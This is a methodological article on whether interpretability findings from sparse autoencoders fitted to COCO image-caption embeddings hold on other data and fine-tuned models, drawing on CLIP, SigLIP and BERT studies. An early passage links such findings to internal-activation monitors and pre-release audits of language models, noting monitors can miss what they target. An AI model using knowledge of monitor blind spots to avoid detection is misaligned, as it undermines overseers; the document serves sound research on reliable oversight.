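# Testing whether interpretability findings from one image-caption dataset hold on other data and on fine-tuned models

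## How embeddings are analysed and where the dataset enters

An image-text model is a neural network that turns images and sentences into vectors in one shared space, so that the vector for a photograph of a dog on a beach is close to the vector for "a dog runs along the sand". CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example, and Google's SigLIP is a later one. The vector for an image or a text is its embedding, a list of several hundred unlabelled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what embeddings encode by passing a dataset through the model, collecting the embeddings and looking for structure, such as a direction along which pictures of food line up. A finding is a claim about the model based on such an analysis.

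Many findings are based on a single dataset, often COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. Embeddings depend on both the inputs and the model, so a pattern in COCO embeddings may come from the model, the dataset, or their combination. A finding transfers if it still holds after a specified change to the dataset or the model.

Developers increasingly act on interpretability findings. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has turned its interpretability research towards monitors that inspect a model's internal vectors and towards investigations of misaligned behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release with a tool that translates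 such vectors into text. If a finding holds only for the data it came from, a monitor based on it can miss what it was built to detect, an audit can wrongly clear a model, and an edit can change something other than the intended behaviour.

### Training on image-text pairs

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, including frequent words from English Wikipedia and the titles of its much-searched articles. They kept at most 20,000 pairs per query.

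CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each training step takes a batch of N matched image-text pairs. The encoders process the images and texts, a linear map brings both sets of outputs to the same number of coordinates, and the model scales every vector to length one. It then computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for all N × N image-text combinations. The training loss falls when the N true pairs become more similar and the other N² − N combinations become less similar. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives just over a billion combinations per step.

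After training, the model can classify images without further examples. A user embeds the names of the candidate classes as texts and picks the class whose embedding is closest to the image's. This works because the relative positions of embeddings carry meaning. But the loss does not constrain what any single coordinate or direction stands for, so finding out requires analysing the embeddings after training.

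Other groups have trained CLIP-type models on other web collections. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) lists LAION, COYO and DataComp among these collections, and describes CLIP's original 400 million image-text pairs as noisy. People write the text that accompanies web images for many purposes besides describing the picture.

### What COCO contains

COCO was created very differently. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) wanted photographs of common objects in ordinary surroundings to train and test programs that locate objects. They drew up 272 candidate categories from an earlier dataset, from lists of frequent words and by asking children aged four to eight to name every object they could see. The researchers then voted on the categories, dropped those for which they could not easily find 5,000 examples, and ended with 91.

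The 2014 release outlines objects in only 80 of these categories. It leaves out hats, shoes and eyeglasses because there were too many of them, blenders and hair brushes because there were too few, and mirrors, windows, doors and street signs because workers found them ambiguous to label. The list never included sky, grass or street because Lin and colleagues restricted it to things with clear boundaries.

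They collected the pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. A search for "dog" tends to return pictures of large, centred dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned scenes with many other objects. The full collection has 328,000 images, which on average show 3.5 of the categories and 7.7 individual objects. Only 10% of the images contain just one category, compared with more than 60% in ImageNet and PASCAL VOC, two older collections.

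The texts come from *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015). Paid crowdworkers wrote five independent captions for each image. They were told to use at least eight words, describe all the important parts of the scene, and leave out unimportant details, anything that might have happened before or afterwards, anything a person in the picture might be saying, and people's proper names. The training and validation sets together contain 123,287 images and 616,435 captions.

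COCO is popular for practical reasons. *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of image captioning, calls it the most commonly used dataset in the field and notes that most papers split it the same way, which makes results comparable. For analysing embeddings, it provides several human-written captions per image and object labels for checking a suspected meaning. It is also small enough to run through a model quickly. Radford and colleagues give its size as roughly 100,000 training photographs, about one for every 4,000 pairs in CLIP's training data.

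COCO's gaps follow from how its makers built it. They searched an amateur photo site for pairs of household objects, and such searches return few X-rays, satellite images, engineering drawings or scanned documents. The captioning rules also excluded whole kinds of language. A worker who recognised a tennis champion was supposed to write something like "a woman swings a racket", whereas CLIP's training texts could easily have named famous people because its search queries included the titles of popular Wikipedia articles. Captions that follow the rules still cover a scene unevenly. Chen and colleagues compared the words that different workers chose for the same image and found that people reliably mention an elephant when they see one but use adjectives like "bright" inconsistently. COCO's captions are therefore a better guide to which objects are present than to how the picture looks.

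### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

One common way to look for structure in embeddings is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$a \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \cdots + z_c d_c, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0.$$

Here *a* is the embedding, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the directions (with *n* = *c*), and each *z*ᵢ is the activation of direction *i* on this input. The set of directions is the dictionary. A concept is one of these directions together with the meaning an analyst gives it. The SAE computes the activations from the embedding in a single pass and sets all but a few of them to zero; some versions keep the *k* largest. Training adjusts the network to bring the sums close to the original embeddings.

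Limiting an SAE to a few directions per embedding can change which concepts an analyst reports. Suppose embeddings had two coordinates and the dictionary held three directions: *d*₁ = (1, 0) for a dog, *d*₂ = (0, 1) for a frisbee and *d*₃ = (0.6, 0.8) for a dog with a frisbee. The embedding (0.6, 0.8) equals both 0.6*d*₁ + 0.8*d*₂ and *d*₃ alone. An SAE limited to one direction per embedding has to use *d*₃, so an analyst would report a "dog with frisbee" concept, where an analyst using another method would have reported "dog" and "frisbee" separately.

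Image-text models also have a modality gap, meaning that image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space even though training pulls matching pairs together. Two images are on average closer to each other than an image is to a text, so inputs can differ along a direction merely because some are images and others are texts.

### Three choices and three points of entry

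Every finding of this kind depends on the choice of model, dataset and method of analysis. Details of the method that researchers choose less deliberately also affect the result. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research that deals mainly with language models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of its directions reappear. They recommend presenting a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition among several. "CLIP has a direction for dogs with frisbees" is therefore shorthand for "this SAE, fitted to these embeddings of this dataset, contains such a direction."

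The dataset enters that longer sentence at three points, and the earliest is the fitting of the directions. An SAE's training loss is an average over the embeddings the researcher supplies, so frequent patterns affect it heavily and patterns that never occur have no effect. Suppose the SAE in the toy space has room for only two directions, with one active at a time. If the dataset consists of dogs alone and dogs with frisbees, the best dictionary is *d*₁ and *d*₃, and the error is zero. If it consists of dogs alone and frisbees alone, the best dictionary is *d*₁ and *d*₂. Given the embedding of a dog with a frisbee, the second SAE would return 0.8*d*₂, which represents a frisbee without a dog. The model gives each picture the same embedding in both cases, so the dictionaries differ only because the samples do.

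The dataset also affects how directions are named. A direction is a list of numbers, so analysts usually interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it most and asking what they have in common. Those inputs can only come from the dataset being used. If a direction responds to black and white stripes, the images that activate it most might show zebras in a collection of wildlife photographs and pedestrian crossings in a collection of street scenes. An analyst who saw only one of these sets might name the direction after zebras or crossings, and would have little reason to doubt the name.

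Finally, analysts average over the dataset to compute scores. One such score is energy, the average activation of a concept over a dataset, which researchers use to decide which concepts matter. Suppose a surfboard concept has an activation of 0.5 on 2% of COCO images and zero on the rest. Its energy is 0.01, so researchers may well decide not to study it. In a surf shop's catalogue, where 80% of pictures show a board, the same direction in the same model has an energy of 0.4.

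In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) studied four models and used COCO to fit directions, find their top examples and compute their average scores. This is a natural way to work, but it means that no step is an independent check on the others. A direction fitted to COCO will tend to have coherent top examples and reasonable average scores on COCO, so agreement between the three steps adds less evidence than it appears to. A test can also change the data for some steps and not others. Researchers can score a COCO dictionary on new images, or they can fit a new dictionary to those images and compare it with the COCO one, but the two tests address different claims.

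### Which changes a finding might not survive

A distribution shift is a difference between the data someone used to learn or measure something and the data they apply it to. The question "Does the finding hold on other data?" covers several shifts, and it helps to separate them because a finding can hold under one but not another.

The most obvious change is in the images, for example from kitchens and street corners to X-rays, or from cluttered scenes to catalogue photographs of single objects. Lin and colleagues saw a large effect from a difference about the size of the second. They took an object detector trained on PASCAL VOC and tested it on the 20 categories that PASCAL and COCO share. Its average precision, a standard score for detection, was 29.6 on PASCAL and 16.9 on COCO. A detector trained on COCO also did worse on COCO than on PASCAL, with 19.1 against 26.8, so part of the first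 detector's drop came from COCO being harder. Scores for findings about embeddings are ambiguous in the same way. A lower score on a new dataset may mean that the finding has failed, or that the dataset would give low scores to any finding of that type.

CLIP computes an image's embedding without using its caption, so changing a dataset's captions doesn't affect its image embeddings. Radford and colleagues describe YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million photographs in which many images have an automatic file name as a title or the camera's exposure settings as a description. Replacing COCO's careful captions with text like this would change the text embeddings and any result that depends on them, such as the size of the modality gap or the meaning of a concept that is active mostly on sentences.

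The amount of data and the way images and texts are paired can also affect the results, even when subject and style stay the same. COCO supplies five captions per image, so an SAE fitted to embeddings of all the images and captions is more likely to use its directions for text than one fitted to equal numbers of each. A smaller sample contains fewer examples of anything rare, so a rare concept can disappear from the results. Some scores also compare each image with its own caption. Such a score can drop when captions match their images only loosely, as on much of the web, even if the images and the texts, taken separately, are distributed as before.

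Finally, researchers can change the model. Fine-tuning continues training a model's weights on a particular task, while prompt-based adaptation keeps the weights fixed and learns a few extra input tokens. Either can change a photograph's embedding, so a direction that tracked dogs before may track something else afterwards, or nothing in particular. Researchers can also switch to a separately trained model, but the two models may not be independent. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* points out that the two billion image-caption pairs in LAION-2B, on which OpenCLIP models were trained, were filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. A pattern shared by CLIP and OpenCLIP is therefore weaker evidence of a general regularity than one shared by two unrelated models.

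In practice, the model and the data tend to change together. A hospital that fine-tunes CLIP on X-rays will want to study that model on X-rays. If a finding from COCO then fails to hold, the cause could be the new weights or the new images. Running COCO through the fine-tuned model and the X-rays through the original model separates the two effects.

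## Writing down the finding and marking what depends on the data

A transfer test needs a written claim that could prove false on new data. "CLIP has a stable core of concepts" is too vague because it doesn't specify the dictionary, the measure of stability or the photographs. So the first step is to write out the finding with its formulas and mark every term that is an average over a dataset. The study by Papadimitriou and colleagues is good to practise on because they defined their scores exactly and released their dictionaries.

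They ran COCO through CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, which gave 600,000 embeddings per model. AIMv2 is autoregressive, meaning it learned by predicting its input piece by piece. They then compared five ways of learning a dictionary and chose BatchTopK, a type of SAE that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of embeddings instead of a fixed number for each one. Even this choice depends on COCO, since they judged the methods by how well each reconstructed COCO embeddings.

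### Four scores and where COCO enters them

The simplest score is energy, the average activation of concept *i*:

$$\text{Energy}_i = \mathbb{E}[z_i] = \Pr(z_i > 0)\times\mathbb{E}[z_i \mid z_i > 0]$$

The right-hand side is the same average written as the product of how often the concept is active and how strongly it is active when it is. For a fixed SAE, a new dataset can change the first factor a lot while barely changing the second.

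*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) instead defines energy as the average *squared* activation. A concept with an activation of 0.5 on 2% of inputs and one with an activation of 0.1 on 10% of inputs both have an energy of 0.01 under the first definition. Under the second, the rarer concept has five times as much energy (0.005 against 0.001). A claim about "high-energy concepts" should therefore include the formula for energy.

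The modality score is the share of a concept's activation that comes from images:

$$\text{ModalityScore}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[z_i]}$$

A score near 1 means that the concept is active almost only on images, and a score near 0 means that it is active almost only on texts. Adding more captions of the same kind changes a fixed concept's energy but not its score, because the score's formula averages over images and texts separately. For example, a concept with an average activation of 0.06 on images and zero on texts has an energy of 0.05 in a collection with five images per text, and 0.01 in a collection with five texts per image.

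Stability compares two dictionaries, *D* and *D′*, each with *c* directions:

$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{P}\ \frac{1}{c}\,\text{Tr}(D^{\top} P D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

The order of directions in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, first matches the two runs' directions one-to-one (*P*, or equivalently *π*) to make their total similarity as large as possible. Stability is the average similarity of the matched directions, and equals 1 if both runs produced the same set.

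The bridge score covers a pair of concepts, *i* on the image side and *j* on the text side:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[z_{\text{image}}^{\top}\, z_{\text{text}}\right] \odot \left(D D^{\top}\right), \qquad B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[z_{\text{image},i}\; z_{\text{text},j}\right]\times (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry. The first factor is large when *i* is active on an image and *j* is active on its caption. The second is large when their directions point the same way. In CLIP, a text concept for bananas has high bridge scores with several image concepts, such as bananas on a table and bananas in someone's hand. Suppose both concepts in such a pair have an activation of 0.5 on the same 2% of image-caption pairs, and their directions have a cosine of 0.4. The first factor is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the bridge score is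 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002. In a collection without bananas, the score would be zero, although the cosine would still be 0.4.

Marking the terms gives this table. It includes two further measurements that the results below depend on.

| Score | Averaged over, or chosen using, COCO | Computed from the directions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | The whole score | Nothing |
| Modality score | Both averages | Nothing |
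| Stability of all concepts | Nothing | The whole score |
| Stability of the highest-energy concepts | Which concepts to compare | Their similarities |
| Bridge score | How often two concepts are active on a matched pair | The cosine of their directions |
| Accuracy of a direction at separating images from texts | The images and captions to separate | Nothing |

The right-hand column still depends on COCO indirectly, because researchers fitted the directions to it. That column changes only when they fit a new dictionary to new data, while the middle column can change even if they keep the old dictionary.

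### What the results say once the terms are marked

Papadimitriou and colleagues measured stability by fitting five SAEs, each with 4,096 concepts, to the same SigLIP2 embeddings from different random starting points. The average stability between runs was 0.16. But 512 of the concepts carried about 99% of the energy, and stability rose to 0.92 when the researchers compared only the top 512 from each run. They concluded that SAEs reliably recover a core of frequently used concepts and that the instability comes from rarely used ones.

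The average concept in the top 512 has roughly 700 times the energy of the average concept outside it. If the matching over all 4,096 concepts also pairs the top 512 with a similarity of 0.92, they contribute about 0.115 of the overall average of 0.16. The other 3,584 then have an average similarity of about 0.05, which means a second run finds almost none of them again.

The 0.92 is good evidence that the core doesn't depend on the random seed. It is much weaker evidence that the core doesn't depend on the dataset, because all five runs used the same COCO embeddings. If the dictionary had a kitchen direction because COCO contains so many kitchens, that direction would probably appear in every run. COCO also determined which 512 concepts to compare.

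The modality scores for all four models cluster near 0 and near 1. Most concepts are active almost only on images or almost only on texts, and the pattern is stronger when each concept is weighted by its energy. The researchers also tested whether these concepts encode little beyond whether the input is an image or a text. They used each concept's direction as a classifier by projecting embeddings onto it and measuring how well the result separated images from captions. An accuracy of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Many directions scored close to 0.5, so they are nearly orthogonal to the directions that distinguish images from texts.

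This second result needs careful wording. Papadimitriou and colleagues write in the abstract published at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025 that the directions are not good modality classifiers. In their preprint, directions with accuracy near chance were particularly common among low-energy concepts, but high-energy concepts often reached an accuracy close to 1, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. Some directions that are less aligned with modality carry substantial energy, so the finding doesn't come only from the rare concepts. But many of the directions that support it are in the part of the dictionary that changes from run to run, so the statement "many concepts are nearly orthogonal to modality" should include the share of energy that those concepts carry.

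### Changing the ratio of images to texts

Papadimitriou and colleagues saw that refitting with new seeds could not show whether the concepts reflect the model or just the statistics of the dataset. They therefore fitted SAEs to seven mixtures of image and text embeddings, from five images per text to five texts per image. They plotted the resulting dictionaries with UMAP, a method designed to draw long vectors as points on a plane while keeping neighbours together. Mixtures with more images produced more image concepts, and likewise for text. But when they scaled each point by its energy, the large points stayed in similar places across the mixtures. They found this in SigLIP2, SigLIP and CLIP, and described this core of high-energy concepts as robust to the dataset's composition.

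The check rules out the possibility that the high-energy concepts depend on one particular balance of images and captions. If they did, they should have moved or vanished somewhere between the two extremes. This is somewhat reassuring for an analyst who uses one caption per image instead of five.

Yet every mixture came from COCO. Write the data as a blend,

$$w \times (\text{COCO images}) + (1 - w) \times (\text{COCO captions}),$$

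and the experiment varied only *w*, from 5/6 to 1/6. Among the images, the proportion of kitchens, dogs and street corners stayed the same, give or take sampling. If surfboards appear in 2% of COCO photographs, they make up 1.7% of all embeddings at one extreme and 0.3% at the other, a fivefold change that affects every image concept equally. A different collection, such as the surf shop's catalogue, would change the proportions among the images themselves.

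The evidence is also visual. The preprint gives no stability score for any two mixtures, and UMAP distorts distances, so "similar places" can't be turned into a number comparable with 0.92. Applying the stability formula to the top 512 concepts from the most image-heavy and the most text-heavy dictionaries would give such a number with little computation. The same calculation, with some extra precautions, works for dictionaries from two different datasets. The preprint also has no limitations section and doesn't state how far beyond COCO its conclusions are meant to apply.

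### Rare in COCO or unstable in the model

The following example uses yaks, which are not among the 80 object categories that COCO labels. It is reasoning with invented numbers, not an experimental result.

Suppose that yaks appear in 30 of the 600,000 embeddings, and that a direction for yaks has an activation of 0.5 on each of them. Its energy would be 0.000025. An SAE without this direction reconstructs 30 embeddings a little worse, which hardly affects a loss averaged over 600,000. Whether an SAE learns the direction then depends largely on its random initialization. One run might have a direction for yaks, another might represent them as cows with long hair, and a third might use that dictionary entry for something else. A researcher comparing these runs would classify the yak concept as low-energy and unstable.

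If the same model processed 600,000 wildlife photographs from the Tibetan plateau, with yaks in one out of ten, the energy of the same direction would be 0.05, or 2,000 times as high. Leaving the direction out would then cause a large error, so most runs would probably find it. The model is the same in both cases and may have represented yaks consistently in both.

So "unstable" describes a concept in an SAE fitted to a particular dataset. Papadimitriou and colleagues partly allow for this when they say that low-energy concepts may still be meaningful but should be treated with caution. Core concepts should be treated with caution too, because a skateboard concept that is in the core on COCO could be unstable in a dictionary fitted to wildlife photographs.

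An analyst can start to address this before collecting new data by separately reporting how often a concept is active and how strongly, the two factors of its energy. A concept that is strongly active on 30 inputs, all showing yaks, can have the same energy as one that is weakly active on 3,000 unrelated inputs. Only the first is a good candidate for being rare in the dataset but real in the model.

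### Whether the one-modality finding comes from the model, the data or the SAE

The finding that most concepts are active for only one modality has had more outside scrutiny than the stability result, so we can ask where it comes from.

COCO is the easiest possible cause of the split between modalities to rule out, because the split also appears on other data. In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) fitted standard SAEs to CLIP embeddings of CC3M, a collection of web images with cleaned-up versions of the text that accompanied them. Many directions were again active for one modality only. They saw the same with CLAP, a model that places music and text in a shared space. They counted whether a direction was ever active on each modality, which is cruder than the modality score, so the agreement with the COCO result is only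 qualitative.

The SAE contributes more to the apparent separation between modalities. Papadimitriou and colleagues point to the step that keeps only the largest activations. Suppose a direction for giraffes leans slightly towards text, so that its projections reach 0.34 on captions and 0.30 on images. If the cutoff is 0.31, the concept will be active only on captions, even though the direction responds to giraffes in both. Its modality score would then be 0, suggesting a separation that is barely present in the embeddings.

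The training loss also affects how many concepts images and text share. Kaushik and colleagues proved that if paired embeddings are similar and a fully split dictionary describes them, then another dictionary exists in which every matched image and text share some activation. The proof allows the second dictionary one extra direction for every pair in the data, which weakens the guarantee, but it shows that a split dictionary is not the only possible description of these embeddings. In their experiments, a loss term that encourages an image and its caption to use the same directions, combined with random masking, produced many more shared concepts.

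Dhimoïla and colleagues got a similar effect when they fitted SAEs to a million LAION embeddings from each of six models, with and without a slight penalty for giving matched images and texts different activations. With the penalty, most directions were active for both modalities. The share of variance explained barely changed, going from 0.859 to 0.837 in the smaller CLIP model and from 0.884 to 0.885 in SigLIP2. So two dictionaries can describe the same embeddings about equally well and support opposite statements about whether "most concepts" belong to one modality. A few high-energy directions remained specific to images or to texts. The claim about the *number* of one-modality concepts is therefore more fragile than the claim that such concepts carry a lot of energy.

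Some evidence also indicates that the split reflects the models. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) fitted one SAE to COCO's images and another to its captions. They then found the image direction and the text direction that best picked out each of 65 object categories. The average cosine distance between the two was 0.511, an angle of about 60 degrees. Directions from separate SAEs always differ somewhat, but image-text pairs were further apart than pairs from two image SAEs or two text SAEs. Lee and colleagues proved for a simplified SAE that if "dog" has one direction for pictures and another for sentences, an SAE with enough room will reconstruct both best by giving each its own concept. They also showed that forcing a single concept to cover both directions leaves part of the signal unexplained. By their formula, the loss at the distance they measured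 is about a quarter of the concept's squared activation.

These two accounts are hard to reconcile. In the synthetic data of Dhimoïla and colleagues, a standard SAE failed to recover shared concepts even when images and texts used exactly the same direction, so the failure came from the SAE. In the synthetic data of Lee and colleagues, a standard SAE did well in that case and had trouble only when the directions differed slightly. The two set-ups used different kinds of SAE, and only the first included concepts specific to one modality. Lee and colleagues also tried the penalty from Dhimoïla and colleagues on SAEs fitted to CC3M. The share of COCO images whose top-ranked caption was correct went from 6.1% to 4.7%, with wide variation between runs, so the penalty brought no visible benefit there. How much of the split a better SAE can remove seems to depend on the type of SAE and perhaps on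 the data, but nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) described most of the CLIP features they studied as cross-modal. This appears to contradict the one-modality finding, but the definitions differ. Their score is the average of the image's share of the activation in each image-text pair, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. For example, if a feature has activations of 0.9 on an image and 0.1 on its caption, and 0.01 and 0.03 on a second pair, it looks balanced on their score (0.575) but image-dominated on the modality score (0.875).

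Yan and colleagues also classified a feature as cross-modal if its score was within one standard deviation of the average over all features, so the label is relative to that average. If the average feature got 20% of its activation from images, a feature with that same share would count as cross-modal, even though 80% of its activation came from text. They report that the scores for plain CLIP do lean towards text. Their "majority" and the one-modality majority on COCO could therefore both correctly describe the same set of features.

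Changing how the model itself is trained gives a more informative contrast. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a modified CLIP model from scratch on 2.2 billion image-text pairs from the MetaCLIP collection. They widened the final layer from 768 to 55,296 coordinates and set all negative outputs to zero. Fewer than 1% of the coordinates were then active on a typical input, so each coordinate could serve as a concept without an SAE. The model classified images about as well as an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison (77.1% against 78.0% on ImageNet, and slightly ahead on average over six benchmarks), but it was somewhat worse at matching COCO images with captions.

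Qin and colleagues applied the modality score to a slightly sparser version of this model and found that most features were active on both images and texts. This was already true 1% of the way through training, so the shared features did not form by separate ones gradually merging. One feature responds to pictures of David Beckham and to his name. An SAE fitted to COCO would be unlikely to reveal such a concept in any model, because COCO's captioning rules exclude people's names.

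Sparse CLIP shows that learning to match images with texts does not by itself force concepts to split by modality. It cannot establish what happens inside the original CLIP, because the weights, training data and method of finding concepts all differ from those in the COCO study. Qin and colleagues also caution that insights from their sparse models do not carry over directly to existing models.

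The evidence suggests that concepts split by modality when a model embeds images and texts in separate regions and the SAE is trained only for reconstruction. Changing the dataset affects this split much less than changing the SAE's loss. A report that "most concepts in CLIP belong to one modality" should therefore mention the SAE before COCO.

### A template for stating a finding

A usable statement fits into three sentences:

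> In *model and version*, a *method, with its size and training loss* fitted to *dataset, with numbers of images and texts* gives *result*. The score is *formula*, averaged over *dataset*. The researchers varied *factors* and kept *other factors* fixed.

Filled in for the stability result, it reads:

BatchTopK SAEs with 4,096 directions, trained with different random seeds to reconstruct 600,000 COCO embeddings from SigLIP2, share a core of similar directions. Stability, the average similarity of matched directions, is 0.92 for the 512 directions with the highest energy (average activation over COCO) and 0.16 for all 4,096. The researchers kept the model, the dataset and the type of SAE fixed.

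## How one dataset can produce a convincing but wrong interpretation

A direction with a high stability score can still have a misleading name, such as "zebras" for one that responds to stripes. The idea that a name may hold on only one dataset goes back to Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied BERT, a language model, so their evidence is about text, not images. But they named each direction from its top examples, as analysts of image-text models usually do.

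### One neuron with three apparent meanings

BERT turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and Bolukbasi and colleagues called each coordinate a neuron. To find out what a neuron encodes, they sorted the sentences in a corpus by that coordinate and read the ones with the highest values.

The top sentences for neuron 221 of the same model had a different theme in each of three datasets. In 164,246 questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Anyone who had only this dataset would have called it a song neuron. In 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top sentences reported dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a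 briefcase.

To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers added 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia, for a total of 624,712, and made lists of ten sentences. Each list held the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the space, or ten random sentences. Two annotators read each list and looked for a shared pattern, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which corpus a list came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

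| Kind of list | Number of lists | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns often changed with the corpus. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have one. Annotators could record several patterns for a single list, so differences between corpora may not explain all of the extra patterns. The samples are also small. All 14 neuron lists from the two Wikipedia-based corpora had a pattern, but only three of the six lists from the novels did.

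The result for random directions matters most for interpretability. The top sentences for a random direction looked as coherent as those for a neuron, even though nobody trained BERT to give that direction a meaning. A coherent list is therefore poor evidence that a direction has any special role in the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem: automated interpretability scores for SAE directions did not separate trained language models from models with randomised weights.

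### Where the patterns came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. The first is that the four corpora occupy regions of the embedding space separate enough that a linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore lie in a different region for each corpus.

That explains why the patterns differ. The second cause, which explains why there are patterns at all, is that sentences with nearby embeddings tend to have related meanings. If the ten top-ranked sentences for a direction all come from one small region of the embedding space, they will share a theme whether or not the direction itself is meaningful.

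To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among a list's ten sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. Their score is 1 if the two distributions match and 0 if they do not overlap. Lists with a pattern averaged 0.026 and lists without one averaged 0.010, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0004). They concluded that the patterns come mainly from local geometry. The test supports the claim that local geometry contributes, but "mainly" is a strong claim when both averages are so close to zero.

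Unusual sentences make this worse. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of questions furthest from all the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question, about a line in a Dr. Dre song, was among the top activations of 56 neurons. Neuron 221 may have looked like a song neuron partly because questions about songs, with their nested quotation marks, lie at the edge of the region Quora questions occupy and so strongly activate many neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% and then 10% of sentences, so outliers don't fully explain it. Still, counting how many other directions share the same top examples is a simple check on any proposed name.

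The third cause is that people see patterns where there are none. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 lists, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 lists. The random lists were a useful control because they showed how often two people agree on a pattern in sentences chosen without using any direction.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

These causes led Bolukbasi and colleagues to distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept:

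- A *global concept* has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along the direction leads to more and more sentences with the concept.
- A *dataset-level concept* also has a direction, but the direction tracks the concept only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- A *local concept* has a cluster but no direction. Sentences about chess may lie close together without any direction along which chess becomes steadily more common.

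The same direction can pick out different content in two datasets, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, and a question site and an encyclopedia each contain two kinds of sentence in equal numbers. The neuron is the first coordinate, so its direction is (1, 0).

| Kind of sentence | Dataset | Embedding | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
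| Question about a song | Question site | (3, 2) | 3 | 3.4 |
| Question about careers | Question site | (1, 2) | 1 | 2.2 |
| Dated event | Encyclopedia | (3, −2) | 3 | 0.2 |
| Description of a plant | Encyclopedia | (1, −2) | 1 | −1.0 |

The neuron perfectly separates songs from careers on the question site and dated events from plants in the encyclopedia. Each analyst's description is correct for one dataset but wrong as a description of the model. "Song" is a dataset-level concept for this neuron, because a high score no longer indicates a song once the second coordinate changes from 2 to −2.

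The model in the example does represent songs along a direction, (0.6, 0.8), and a cutoff of 3 along it picks out the song questions from all four groups. But both directions rank songs above careers on the question site, so someone with data from only that site could not tell which direction to prefer.

If chess questions had the embedding (2, 2), they would form a local concept. Moving right from the careers questions would lead into the chess cluster and then out of it, and no direction would give chess a higher score than both its neighbours.

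The neuron could also have a single broader meaning. Song questions and dated events both tend to contain names, so (1, 0) might be a global direction for names that each analyst labelled too narrowly. Something similar could be true of the real neuron 221. All nine sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues print for it, three from each corpus, name a person, a band or an organisation. Names are common in encyclopedias and novels, so nine sentences can't settle the question. Even so, a conflict between two datasets rules out only the narrow labels, not a consistent broader meaning.

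### What the word counts show

Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for global directions, using words as stand-ins for concepts. They took 915 words that appear at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus into five equal groups by activation. They called a neuron-word pair monotonic if the word's count rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest.

| Corpora in which the pair is monotonic | Share of neuron-word pairs |
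|---|---|
| A given single corpus | 22.7% to 29.6% |
| Two given corpora | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three given corpora | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

In one corpus, five different numbers in random order are monotonic with a probability of 2/5!, or 1.7%. If word counts had nothing to do with activation, a pair would be monotonic in all four corpora with a probability of (1/60)⁴, about one in 13 million. The 1.9% in the last row is therefore far above chance, and its similarity to the one-corpus rate of 1.7% is not evidence that no direction is global.

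A stricter comparison takes the high rates in single corpora as given and asks how often they would coincide if the corpora were unrelated:

$$0.270 \times 0.227 \times 0.296 \times 0.278 \approx 0.005$$

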